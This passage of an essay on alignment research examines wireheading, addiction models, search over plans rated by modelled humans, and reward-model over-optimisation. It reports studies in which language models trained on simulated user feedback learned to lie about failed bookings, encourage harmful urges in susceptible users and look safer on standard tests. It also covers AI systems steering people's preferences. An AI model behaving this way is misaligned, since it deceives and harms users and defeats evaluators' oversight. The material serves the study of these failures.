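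Redish's equation makes the unusual prediction that blocking, an effect psychologists had known since the 1960s, should not occur with drugs. In blocking, an animal that already knows a light predicts food learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light, because the food is no surprise and there is no error to learn from. A drug should always produce an error, so in the example above, a new cue added after training would gain 0.1 per trial from the drug but nothing from the sweet.

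The first tests went against Redish's theory. As he recounts, Panlilio and colleagues found in 2007 that blocking occurred even when the outcome was a drug. In *Learning that a cocaine reward is smaller than expected*, Marks, Kearns and colleagues (2010) let rats press two levers for equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. If every dose adds value, the remaining lever should have become more attractive, but the results didn't fit that prediction.

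In 2014 Jaffe and colleagues looked at individual rats and found that all of them showed blocking for food and most showed it for nicotine. The rats that responded most strongly to nicotine did not show blocking for it, as the equation predicts. Redish connects this with evidence that only a minority of animals and people who take drugs lose control of their use.

He also predicted that a trained animal would show one dopamine surge at the cue and another at the drug. Researchers have observed both, though in different parts of the nucleus accumbens, so a single $\delta$ is too simple. *Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids* (2025) still treats a persistently positive prediction error as a leading hypothesis for why drug cues trigger craving. But *Disordered gambling* objects that the model gives drugs a unique power to addict, whereas gambling seems to involve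 similar learning without any drug. It also reports that tests in humans have been less conclusive.

The equation is therefore a reasonable model of some individuals but a poor model of most. An AI that used it for everyone would simulate people who are easier to addict than most of Jaffe's rats, and would predict that almost anyone exposed to the implant for long enough will come to want it above all else.

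### What a single number leaves out

Brains also value things in several ways at once. Redish distinguishes a planning system, which works out what an action will lead to, from a habit system, which stores how good the action has been. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for cheese, and researchers then make the cheese nauseating. The rat stops pressing if it is planning but continues if it is acting from habit.

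Habit and planning may even rank the same rewards differently. Rats will press a lever more times for cocaine than for saccharin, but when Serge Ahmed's laboratory gave the same rats a choice between the two, they reliably took the saccharin. Redish's explanation is that working for a reward probably engages habit, and choosing between rewards probably engages planning. An AI that fits one reward variable to such a rat will rank the two rewards differently depending on which experiment it uses.

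Keramati and Gutkin (2012), in *Drug-dominated dopamine circuits spiral addicts down to a cognitive/behavioral conflict*, modelled a hierarchy of valuation systems, ranging from habits to more abstract, cognitive levels. Drugs gradually raise the value of drug-seeking at the habit level, while its value at the cognitive level stays low. The simulated addict therefore seeks the drug despite rating it poorly, as some human addicts do in experiments. In this model, direct stimulation of reward would corrupt what the simulated addict chooses but have little effect on what they endorse.

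*Addiction as a disorder of belief* describes how the corruption might spread further. Drug cues trigger strong prediction errors, which the brain can remove by returning to a view the person held when they first used the drug, that it is worth taking. The person then judges, all things considered, that they should take it. On this theory, dopamine could lead to something like endorsement, although the new belief is unstable. A person who changes their mind whenever the cues are out of sight belongs to the easy version of the device case, because their approval would not survive calm reflection.

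*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) recalculates even the pull of a single cue each time the cue appears, which fits the salty water experiment.

#### Reward from inside the brain

In textbook reinforcement learning, the reward comes from outside the learner. Byrnes points out in *Reward Function Design* that a brain can also produce reward just by thinking. For example, if you realise an hour after hearing a confusing remark that it was a compliment, you feel good even though nothing around you has changed.

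Byrnes suggests that brains work this way because some important facts are out of sight. If only the sight of a spider felt bad, you could stop the bad feeling by closing your eyes, so the brain's reward system also has to respond to the belief that a spider is nearby. He thinks pride works similarly, and that people may imagine how others see them thousands of times a day for the small reward it gives. This is speculation, but if it is right, people constantly raise their own reward even when the thing it normally responds to is absent, and a rule against direct stimulation would need to allow for daydreaming.

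Reward in a brain still depends partly on the state of the body. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* gives the example of planning to eat a salty cracker. The brain has learned that crackers contain salt, but how rewarding the plan feels also depends on how much salt the body has. Byrnes calls this a partly grounded reward. By contrast, a reward learned entirely from human feedback depends on the accuracy of what the network learned, so if the network overrates crackers, no signal from a body will correct it.

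#### Tolerance and bodily regulation

When a drug repeatedly floods the receptors that respond to it, brain cells adjust and the same dose has less effect. In an influential theory that Solomon and Corbit proposed in 1974, a drug produces a strong pleasant reaction followed by an unpleasant one. With repeated use, the pleasant reaction shrinks and the unpleasant one grows, until the user needs the drug just to feel normal.

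Animals also regulate how much of a drug they take. In Tsibulsky and Norman's model, rats that give themselves cocaine keep the level in their bodies near a target by pressing a lever when it drops too low. Redish suggests that this model describes animals that aren't addicted, but not the addicted minority.

These findings affect how to interpret a simulated person's later approval of the implant. Someone with no tolerance would report the same delight on day 300 as on day 1, while someone with tolerance might feel ordinary with the device on and dreadful with it off, and would still vote to keep it. These theories are about drugs, though, and an electrode might not produce tolerance in the same way.

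### Bounded rewards can still derail a learner

Bodily needs limit how much reward a person can get, because relief ends once the need is met. A modeller might hope that building such needs into a simulated person would make directly stimulating reward harmless. Metoyer (2026) tested this idea in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, using simple artificial agents that have needs.

The agents moved around a small grid where they had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They had needs to explore, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need grew over time on a scale from 0 to 1 and started at 0.5. Metoyer defined the agent's drive $d$ as the sum of the squared needs, and rewarded any fall in it. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the rewards add up to

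$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} (d_t - d_{t+1}) = d_0 - d_T \le 0.75$$

because everything between the beginning and the end cancels out. No behaviour can earn more than 0.75 from the needs. Metoyer then gave some agents an extra action that reset every need to zero, which works as direct stimulation.

The agents learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs without the extra action, but in only 2 of 80 with it. On another task, they succeeded in 20 of 20 runs without it and 0 of 20 with it.

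These agents weren't following the best plan available. On the layouts Metoyer checked, an agent that resets its needs once or twice and also reaches the goal can earn at least 1.46 in total, but the trained agents earned about 0.7. They acted almost at random, picking up the key in most episodes but opening the door in only 14 to 17 per cent of them. Metoyer doesn't establish why, but one likely reason is that relief from picking up the key and opening the door normally guides the agent towards the goal, and the reset action supplies that relief before the agent does either.

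A penalty of 0.1 per reset restored the task in all 20 runs, though Metoyer had predicted that this penalty would be too small. A penalty of 0.01 restored it in only 3.

The experiment used one standard learning algorithm in two small grid worlds, and Metoyer makes no claim about evolved rewards. But the result undermines the idea that limiting reward is enough protection. In a cognitive model that learns in a similar way, an implant could satisfy the simulated person's needs so easily that they never learn to value much else. An AI that then asked them what matters in life would get a poor answer, even though the implant never gave them an unusual amount of reward.

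### Should an AI aim at human reward at all?

An AI might use a person's reward function as its guide to what that person values. In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin assesses this proposal by asking whether a life that scored highly on that measure would be good for the person living it. He defines the human reward function as an innate disposition to treat some stimuli as good or bad for the purpose of learning. Food, sex and some social contact count as positive, and injury and illness as negative, but people have to learn to value ice cream, books and particular friends.

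The proposal does better than one might expect. If people need real friendships to get much social reward, a high-reward life would contain good relationships, plenty of food and little physical suffering. Butlin thinks knowledge, skill and achievement are among the goods it would most likely lack. But some researchers argue that progress in learning is also rewarding, which would add knowledge and skill. Other rewards may explain why people like to play and reach goals, in which case the life would also include achievement and excellence.

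Butlin then gives three reasons for pessimism, and the implant is relevant to all of them. One comes from the computer scientist Andrew Barto, who asked where the learner ends and its environment begins. In standard reinforcement learning, the learner receives reward as an input, but people's brains have to work out from sights, tastes and sounds how rewarding a situation is, and generate the reward signal themselves. On Barto's view, the learner is therefore something like a little person inside the head, and the rest of the brain is part of its environment. An electrode that sends the right signal then gives this inner learner a high-reward life, whatever happens to the person.

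Butlin's next worry involves the experience machine, a thought experiment that Robert Nozick published in 1974. The machine would give you any experiences you like, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while cutting you off from the world. Many philosophers judge that this would not be a good life. A very pleasant life in the machine would score highly if pleasure is the same thing as reward, but not necessarily if pleasure is only a signal of reward or one kind of reward. There is some reason to distinguish pleasure from reward, since Redish notes that when people could stimulate their own brains, the current that most encouraged them to repeat it was not always the most pleasant.

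People may not have a single reward function. Their several learning systems might use different reward functions, or reinforcement learning might be the wrong description of human choice.

Anyone who builds a cognitive model must answer Barto's question. If reward depends on states of the world, such as having a friend, a simulated electrode doesn't change the reward unless the modeller includes it among the rewarded states. If reward is a signal that arrives at the learner, the electrode's signal counts fully as reward.

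*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) suggests aiming at learned values instead. It describes human values as concepts that cover situations in which we have received reward, and that we now value for their own sake. Someone who values their friends in this way would lose something in the experience machine. But the account is less helpful after the operation, because a person who has received stimulation for months may have learned to value the device for its own sake too. Sotala gives more weight to things people like than to things they only want, but this would discount a compulsion only if it brought no pleasure.

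### Does a learner want reward it has never had?

People who have never taken heroin mostly don't want it, even if they believe it would be extremely rewarding. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, thinks that trained AIs, too, will often not want something just because it would be highly rewarding. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever thoughts and decisions came before it, but doesn't automatically make the learner care about reward. For example, when you eat pizza with friends, the reward makes you more likely to think "the pizza shop is nearby" and act on that thought.

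His example is a robot that earns reward by putting rubbish in a bin. It later discovers that pressing a button would deliver reward directly. It can predict that pressing the button would make it want to press the button again, but that gives it no reason to start, because it has learned to care about rubbish. It may even avoid the button, since a robot that only pressed buttons would stop tidying up.

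Theorems guarantee that some algorithms end up maximising reward, but Turner argues that these theorems assume conditions that don't hold in real life, such as enough exploration to find every reward. If the theorems applied to people, everyone would eventually seek out a very rewarding drug, even if it were on the other side of the world.

Byrnes argues that people refuse addictive drugs, even though their reward function would favour taking them, because they plan with learned value estimates that count addiction as bad. Some go further and change their own reward; for example, an opioid addict may take naltrexone.

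Byrnes also explains why a person who learns about reward signals doesn't usually come to want the signals themselves. As a child, you learn that eating candy predicts reward. Later you learn that activity in your brain predicts it just as well. By then you already predict the reward from the candy, so no prediction error remains to attach value to the brain activity. Byrnes calls this "finders keepers" and notes that it is related to blocking.

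Exposure can remove this protection. Turner accepts that an AI that happens to hit its reward button early in training will become more likely to hit it again, and he advises keeping the button away until the AI can foresee the consequences. If Redish's equation holds for the person, finders keepers also fails, because the device continues to produce errors that earlier learning can't cancel. Each pulse can then attach value to whatever the person is thinking about, including the device.

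There are good replies to Turner's argument. He later added a note that his essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly and don't plan with a model of the world. People do plan, and a planner that chooses whatever it predicts will bring the most reward could choose the implant without ever having tried it, if its predictions were accurate. Turner also concedes that people care about pleasure to some degree. He expects that most would rather have the pleasure of pizza without the pizza than eat pizza that gave them no pleasure.

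Byrnes thinks the outcome for planners depends on what they have learned to want. He expects most people to have only a weak drive for reward, which competes with their other desires rather than replacing them. But he warns that if learning keeps fitting an AI's desires more closely to its reward function, the AI will eventually exploit errors in that function and may wirehead.

Suppose the person values time with friends at 5 and predicts that the implant would deliver 10 units of reward but end those friendships. If they compare predicted rewards, they choose the implant. If they compare the things they currently value, they refuse it, because they would lose something they value at 5 and gain nothing they want. The person knows the same facts in both cases. In a cognitive model, the designer decides which comparison the simulated person makes, so an AI that observes whether someone who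 has never had the implant accepts or refuses it may learn more about the designer than about the person.

### When a model is easier or harder to corrupt than a person

| Modelled human | What makes it easier to corrupt | What makes it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Brain emulation | An operator can stimulate any part without surgery, and the simulated person can't leave | If it is accurate, its tolerance and competing systems resist as a real brain's would |
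| Cognitive model | One variable may control everything, with no tolerance unless someone adds it | A designer can tie reward to the state of the world, so that a simulated electrode has no effect |
| Language model | A sentence in the request can stand in for months of stimulation | It has no reward system in which to induce a craving, and a fresh conversation removes the earlier wording |
| Reward model | No body or second system can contradict a mistaken score | It doesn't change between uses unless someone retrains it |

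The entries for the language model and the reward model assume that developers are no longer training either model. If the AI's conversations become new training data, a corrupted answer can persist after the conversation ends.

A language model can't be addicted, but this makes little difference when an AI is deciding whether to operate, because the AI acts on the answer and can get a favourable one far more easily from a model than from a person. It can put its question to the model a thousand times in different words and keep the answer it prefers. Getting a real patient's approval might take months of stimulation, during which tolerance could set in, family members could object and the patient could ask someone to take away the dial.

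An emulation would be the hardest of the four to push into giving an answer the real person would never give. It is also the most likely to reproduce the hard version of the device case, in which the simulated person learns to approve of the implant just as the real person would.

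## Searching for whatever a modelled human will approve

An AI that can question a modelled human using little compute can generate thousands of plans, show each one to the model and carry out the plan with the highest rating. No real person is involved until the plan goes ahead, so the AI can go wrong without any incentive to alter anyone. A plan might get a high rating because it is good, because it exploits an error in the model, or because it includes something like the brain implant, which would make the simulated person approve of it. A search that uses only the ratings can't distinguish between these cases.

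### Siren worlds

Armstrong explained the danger with a thought experiment about a superintelligent AI that is secretly malicious but tightly constrained. The AI may only design future worlds and show them to human inspectors, with a plan for creating each one. If the inspectors approve of a world, the AI must carry out the plan for it honestly, so the AI is free only to choose which worlds to show.

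Any test the inspectors use will be far simpler than an entire future world, so a world can pass every test and still contain enormous suffering. Armstrong calls this a siren world, and he describes one that he thinks would fool him. At first it looks complicated and frightening. As he studies it, he seems to learn what he really values, and each doubt becomes another reason to approve.

The argument does not depend on the AI being malicious. Any siren world that a malicious AI could design is already one of the possible worlds, so a harmless program that searches all of them for the highest rating could find it too.

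Armstrong argues that a bad world can win approval without hiding anything, so good worlds might not win even if they outnumber siren worlds, which need extra machinery to hide suffering. He describes a "marketing world", which is designed entirely to impress the inspector and may be terrible in every other respect. Good worlds are at a disadvantage because the people in them don't spend their days proving that they are happy. Armstrong compares two superintelligences, one with a population of independent, happy people and the other with lifelike puppets. If an inspector scores both worlds on a scale that the superintelligences know, the second can make its puppets do whatever scores best.

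Extra checks don't solve the problem if the search continues until something passes them. If designers add an automated test before the human inspection, the search will favour worlds that do well on both.

The argument shows that misleading worlds can exist, but not how common they are. The risk depends on how rare they are compared with the number of worlds the AI examines.

### How the winner changes as the search grows

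Suppose that 89.9 per cent of an AI's possible plans are mediocre, 10 per cent are good and 0.1 per cent are misleading. The modelled human rates mediocre plans 5 and good plans 8, which is what they are really worth. It rates misleading plans 10, but they are really worth −20. The AI draws $N$ plans at random and keeps the one with the highest rating. A misleading plan wins whenever at least one is in the sample, so

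$$P(\text{misleading plan wins}) = 1 - 0.999^N$$

All these numbers are illustrative.

| Plans searched | Winner is good | Winner is misleading | Average rating of winner | Average true worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 0.1% | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 64.5% | 1.0% | 7.0 | 6.7 |
| 23 | 89.1% | 2.3% | 7.8 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 90.5% | 9.5% | 8.2 | 5.3 |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 63.2% | 9.3 | −9.7 |
| 10,000 | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | 10.0 | −20.0 |

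In every row, the modelled human is wrong about only one plan in a thousand. More searching improves the results until the AI has looked at 23 plans, after which the results get worse while the ratings keep improving. If misleading plans were ten times rarer, the AI could search about ten times as many plans at the same risk, so a better model delays the problem but doesn't remove it.

Training can have the same effect as searching. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. Before training, a system produces two of them 49 per cent of the time each, and their true acceptability is 0.9 and 0.6. It produces the third 2 per cent of the time. The third output's acceptability is 0.4, but the reward model scores it highest. Average acceptability is 0.743. Training multiplies each output's probability by $\exp(r/\lambda)$,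 where $r$ is its score and a smaller $\lambda$ means stronger optimisation. As $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero, the system produces the third output almost every time, and average acceptability falls to 0.4.

### Limits on the search and what they cost

Armstrong mainly suggests that the AI choose at random among all the plans people would consider acceptable, or take the first acceptable one it finds, instead of looking for the best plan. In the example above, taking the first plan rated 8 or higher gives a good plan 99 per cent of the time, after an average of about ten attempts. The average true worth is 7.7, higher than in any row of the table.

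This works only if designers set the threshold correctly. If they ask for a rating of 9, only misleading plans qualify, and the AI keeps searching until it finds one. A lower threshold also doesn't improve the aspects of a plan that the rating leaves out, as someone objected in the discussion of Armstrong's argument.

Designers could instead search a limited random sample. Armstrong thinks that a thousand random worlds would be very unlikely to include a siren world, but also unlikely to include a good one, and that finding good ones might take at least a trillion. Suppose that one world in $10^{100}$ is acceptable and one in $10^{120}$ is misleading. A sample of $10^{110}$ would almost certainly include an acceptable world, with only about a one in ten billion chance of including a misleading one. But a safe sample size exists only if misleading worlds are much rarer than acceptable ones,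 and designers can't learn from the ratings whether they are.

Armstrong also suggests considering only realistic choices. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions lead to about 33 million possible futures, which is few enough that a siren world is unlikely to turn up by chance. He adds that none of the decisions may involve switching on an AI that itself seeks the inspectors' approval. Fitting the implant would have to be ruled out too. If it is one of the 25 decisions, half of the futures contain a person with the device, who may well approve of it. A smaller search protects against rare errors in the model, but not against an ordinary option that changes the person who gives the rating.

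*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) supports limits of this general kind. It establishes conditions under which a sufficiently capable AI pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes provably tends towards catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour is safe. Under these conditions, limiting the AI's capabilities by the right amount prevents catastrophe and still produces valuable results. As with the threshold, the right amount is hard to find.

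### Over-optimisation of reward models

Researchers have measured the same rise and fall with reward models. They call it over-optimisation, which means a system's score on the reward model keeps improving after its real quality starts to decline.

The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. They then optimised against the smaller models using reinforcement learning or best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

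They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is how far the distribution of answers has moved from where it started. With $d$ as the square root of this divergence, the gold score for best-of-$n$ sampling followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The score rises until $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then falls, and by the formula it is back at its starting point when $d$ has doubled. Gao and colleagues fitted the curve to samples of up to 1,000 answers and then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve with $\log d$ in place of the second $d$. Two years later, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this second curve also fitted methods that train directly on preferences without a separate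 reward model.

Gao and colleagues could not find a clear rule for how the amount of training data affects these curves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. Let $M$ be the number of comparisons, $K$ the permitted KL divergence, $\sigma$ the spread of true rewards and $p$ the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given request. They prove that the average gain in true reward can be at most

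$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The data limit arises because people can judge at most $2M$ different answers in $M$ comparisons. Rewards are independent in this simplified setting, so the AI knows nothing about any other answer and gains nothing on average by choosing one. The best it can do is pick the highest-reward answer among the relevant ones people have judged. If there are $m$ of these and their rewards are drawn from a bell curve, the highest exceeds the average by only about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log m}$.

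Aouad and colleagues conclude that $K$ should grow in step with $\log(pM)$. If it grows more slowly, the AI misses some of the available improvement, and if it grows faster, the AI risks over-optimising. For best-of-$N$ sampling, $K$ is roughly $\log N - 1$, so the number of answers worth searching grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller reward models, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 candidate answers per request. The best gold score grew almost exactly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, although for the smallest reward model $\log M$ fitted about as well. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40 per cent, so more comparisons make further search worthwhile, but the benefit grows very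 slowly. They have not yet tested the rule with human preferences.

Language models that act as judges can have the same problem. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and science questions. A weaker AI judge rewarded each answer by checking it against a list of criteria, and a stronger judge graded answers to separate test questions every 20 training steps. On the medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score kept rising to 72 per cent. On the science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 percentage points from its peak.

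A judge that was always too harsh by the same amount couldn't cause this pattern, because its scores would still rise with the other judge's. Yang and colleagues accept that the stronger judge's errors might have changed during training, but the models' answers also became more repetitive and formulaic.

Their remedy leaves out a random selection of criteria at each step, so that no criterion earns a reward every time. With about half the criteria missing, the larger model's late science score averaged 57.4 per cent instead of 50.4. The medical score improved by only 2 points. Even with the remedy, the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak.

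Retraining the reward model on new human judgements has similar limits. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation but helps less each time. This qualifies the earlier success of Christiano and colleagues, who kept collecting comparisons while their simulated robots trained.

A decline isn't inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them all correctly, so searching harder with it does no harm. An error matters if it favours some answers over others and optimisation makes those answers more common. In the numerical example, the AI would be safe if the misleading plans were overrated but still scored below 8.

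### Training a language model to please simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to earn good ratings from simulated users. A second language model wrote the users' replies and ratings. The main model they trained was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already received safety training and almost always behaved well at first. After each round, the researchers trained it to produce more conversations like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated.

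They built four scenarios, with about 128,000 opening situations in total.

| Scenario | How the simulated user behaves | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Describes a harmful urge, such as drinking or theft, and likes replies that support it | Encourage the urge and leave out its consequences |
| Booking | Can't see that the booking system has failed, and dislikes hearing about errors | Say the booking succeeded, or discourage the user from making it |
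| Advice | Is unsure about trying something harmful, but enjoys it and gives better ratings if they do | Play down the risks so that the user goes ahead |
| Politics | Reveals a political opinion in a question | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The researchers also found it in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

At first, every simulated user could be influenced into rewarding harmful replies. For the therapy scenario, Williams and colleagues then reduced the susceptible share to as little as 2 per cent. The descriptions implied that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions. The model learned to tell the two groups apart, encouraging harmful urges in the susceptible users and giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could still do this when the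 descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

Standard tests mostly failed to detect the change. Scores for toxicity and sycophancy (the tendency to tell people what they want to hear) were often close to the original model's, and they were no different when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible.

The researchers tried two kinds of fix:

- **More safety training.** They mixed examples from standard safety datasets into each round. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when these examples made up 75 per cent of the training data. But it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was.
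- **Filtering the conversations.** Another language model removed conversations it considered harmful before they could be used for training. The researchers tried four versions, including one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the booking scenario, it stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, and the model learned to steer users away from booking instead.

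With filtering, behaviour had to pass both the simulated user and the filter, and training produced behaviour that did. Armstrong predicted this would happen when designers add checks to a search.

In some experiments, the model also wrote out its reasoning. It almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user, even when that meant misreading the user's situation. Williams and colleagues caution that such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

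Williams and colleagues call the behaviour "feedback gaming" because it mostly exploits flaws in how users give ratings, without making deep or lasting changes to what they value. The advice scenario comes closest to the implant. The simulated user starts out undecided, and the AI steers them towards an experience that makes them more approving afterwards. Williams and colleagues admit that this scenario is unrealistic, since the harmful choice always leads to a good experience. They wrote the vulnerability into the simulation, so the experiment shows what training leads to when users can be manipulated, but not how many real users can be.

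### Do simulated people respond as real people do?

Williams and colleagues didn't test their models on real users, which would have been expensive and ethically difficult. They argue that at least a small minority of people might give ratings like those in the simulation, and that this is enough. They also cite a separate study in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about whether their answers were correct. But in their own simulation, Llama-3-8B didn't play the users in the advice scenario realistically, so they replaced it with GPT-4o-mini.

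Models may also represent some people less accurately than others. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, cites evidence that models mispredict the judgements of minority raters even when they predict the majority well. The opinions language models express match those of liberal, educated, Western people more closely than those of other groups. If 60 per cent of a reward model's raters like direct answers and 40 per cent prefer caveats, the model will favour directness for everyone. People in the minority may also be most at risk when an AI searches widely for high scores, because the model makes more errors about them.

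Simulations can be checked against experiments with real people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with an AI or a human persuader. The researchers compared the results with those of people who had chatted about something neutral.

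In the first two experiments, the AI systems moved opinions by an average of about 14 points. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3 points, even though they had helped choose the issues and prepared for about eight hours. Among people who started out opposed to a position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI. The AI outperformed human persuaders in 45 of the 49 subgroups the researchers examined. A brief conversation can shift the stated opinions of ordinary people, not just the susceptible minority that Williams and colleagues assumed.

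The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human typing speeds and message lengths, it made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and people mostly could not tell which persuaders were making things up. A modelled human that reliably rejected false claims would therefore be a poor copy of these participants, although designers might prefer it as a judge.

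In the fourth experiment, each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with the neutral chat, the AI increased donations by 21.3 pence per person and professional canvassers by 6.6 pence.

These effects mostly faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. Among those who answered, the AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

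The participants were online volunteers, and the study didn't compare them with simulated versions of themselves. A useful comparison would check whether simulated people change their minds as much as real ones and revert at the same rate. Reversion is harder for a language model to simulate, because it can answer right after a persuasive message but without going through the following ten months. An AI that chooses plans by asking a simulated person immediately after making its case may select for approval that the real person would mostly lose within a year.

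## Which moment's preferences should count

If the person's approval of the implant fades within a year, the AI that relied on it made a bad prediction, which a better model could correct. But if the person refuses the implant today and would still be glad of it ten years after getting it, better prediction doesn't help. The AI needs a rule for deciding which of these judgements to act on.

### A decision process in which the goal can change

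Reinforcement learning usually describes a problem as a Markov decision process. This has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues extend it to a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, in which the AI's actions can change the person's reward function as well as the world:

$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$$

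$S$ is the set of states of the world, $A$ is the set of actions, and $\Theta$ is the set of cognitive states $\theta$ the person could be in, each with its own reward function $R_\theta$. The rule $T(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ moves the world from $s$ to $s'$ and the person from $\theta$ to $\theta'$. Any $R_\theta$ can score any step, including steps when the person is in a different cognitive state, much as a sober person can judge what they would do when drunk.

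A policy is optimal for $\theta$ if it earns the highest possible total of $R_\theta$ over the horizon, the $H$ steps the AI plans for. The process is **normatively ambiguous** if no single policy is optimal for every cognitive state the person could reach. The implant is an example, because the best policy for the present person is never to operate, while the best policy for the later person is to keep the current on.

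Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI already knows all of these reward functions and how its actions change the person, so any remaining difficulty can't be due to ignorance.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes or keeps Bob a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. His two reward functions score the AI's actions as follows.

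| | AI shows conspiracy theories | AI does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | −100 | 10 |
| Influenced Bob | 100 | −100 |

One apparently reasonable goal is to maximise Bob's reward as he feels it at each moment. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward:

$$U_{\text{RT}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Bob starts in his natural state. If the AI influences him at every step, the first step scores −100 and each later one scores 100, for a total of $100(H-2)$ over $H$ steps. Doing nothing scores $10H$. Over two steps, influence scores 0 and inaction 20, so the AI leaves Bob alone. Over three steps, influence scores 100 and inaction 30. The AI therefore turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist whenever it plans more than two steps ahead, although he objects at the start.

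Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two cognitive states, predictable effects and an irreversible change from one state to the other. If the person's average reward after the change can exceed the best average available without it, an AI maximising real-time reward over a long enough horizon will cause the change. In an illustrative case where the day of the implant operation scores −100, every later day scores 10, and a day without the implant scores 5, the operation gives a higher total reward for any horizon of 23 days or more.

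Influenced Bob does score his days higher, but this makes the AI right only if 100 points from one Bob are worth the same as 100 points from the other. Carroll and colleagues show that this assumption can lead to strange results, using numbers that would suit a device that lifts mood. Before stimulation, the person gives 5 to a day without it and 0 to a day with it. Afterwards, they give 25 to a day without it and 20 to a day with it. Both versions of the person would rather the AI left them alone, so the case isn't normatively ambiguous. Yet over ten days, an AI maximising real-time reward stimulates them for nine and stops on the tenth, because this earns 185 points and leaving them alone earns only 50.

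Natural Bob can't protect himself by exaggerating, either. If he changed his −100 to −100,000, influenced Bob could inflate his own score in response, and neither would have a reason to stop.

### Locking in the preferences someone starts with

The obvious alternative is to score every step by Bob's initial preferences, replacing $\theta_t$ in the formula with $\theta_0$. Every conspiracy theory then scores −100, no matter how much Bob would later enjoy it, so the AI does nothing.

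But if the AI first meets Bob when he is already a conspiracy theorist, the same rule makes it show him conspiracy theories at every step. If a chance event returned him to his natural state, the AI would influence him back into believing conspiracy theories, over his objections. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Updating the AI's model of Bob from time to time may not help, because if he is still locked in, he will ask for more conspiracy theories. Similarly, an AI that first met the implant patient a month after the operation would defend the implant against any doubts the patient developed later.

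Lock-in can also happen without anyone interfering with the person beforehand. In another example, a therapy chatbot learns Charlie's preferences while he endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot then encourages those patterns, even if Charlie would have come to question them himself.

Judging by initial preferences doesn't stop the AI from changing people, as Carroll and colleagues show with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would hate it and would score each step of his new life −10. An AI that follows Derek's initial preferences makes him a poet and keeps him one, however much he objects.

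Derek wants a change he would later resent, whereas the implant patient refuses one they would later welcome. An AI that always follows a person's earlier preferences would protect the patient but make Derek miserable. An AI using real-time reward would leave Derek alone, but it would operate on the patient despite their refusal.

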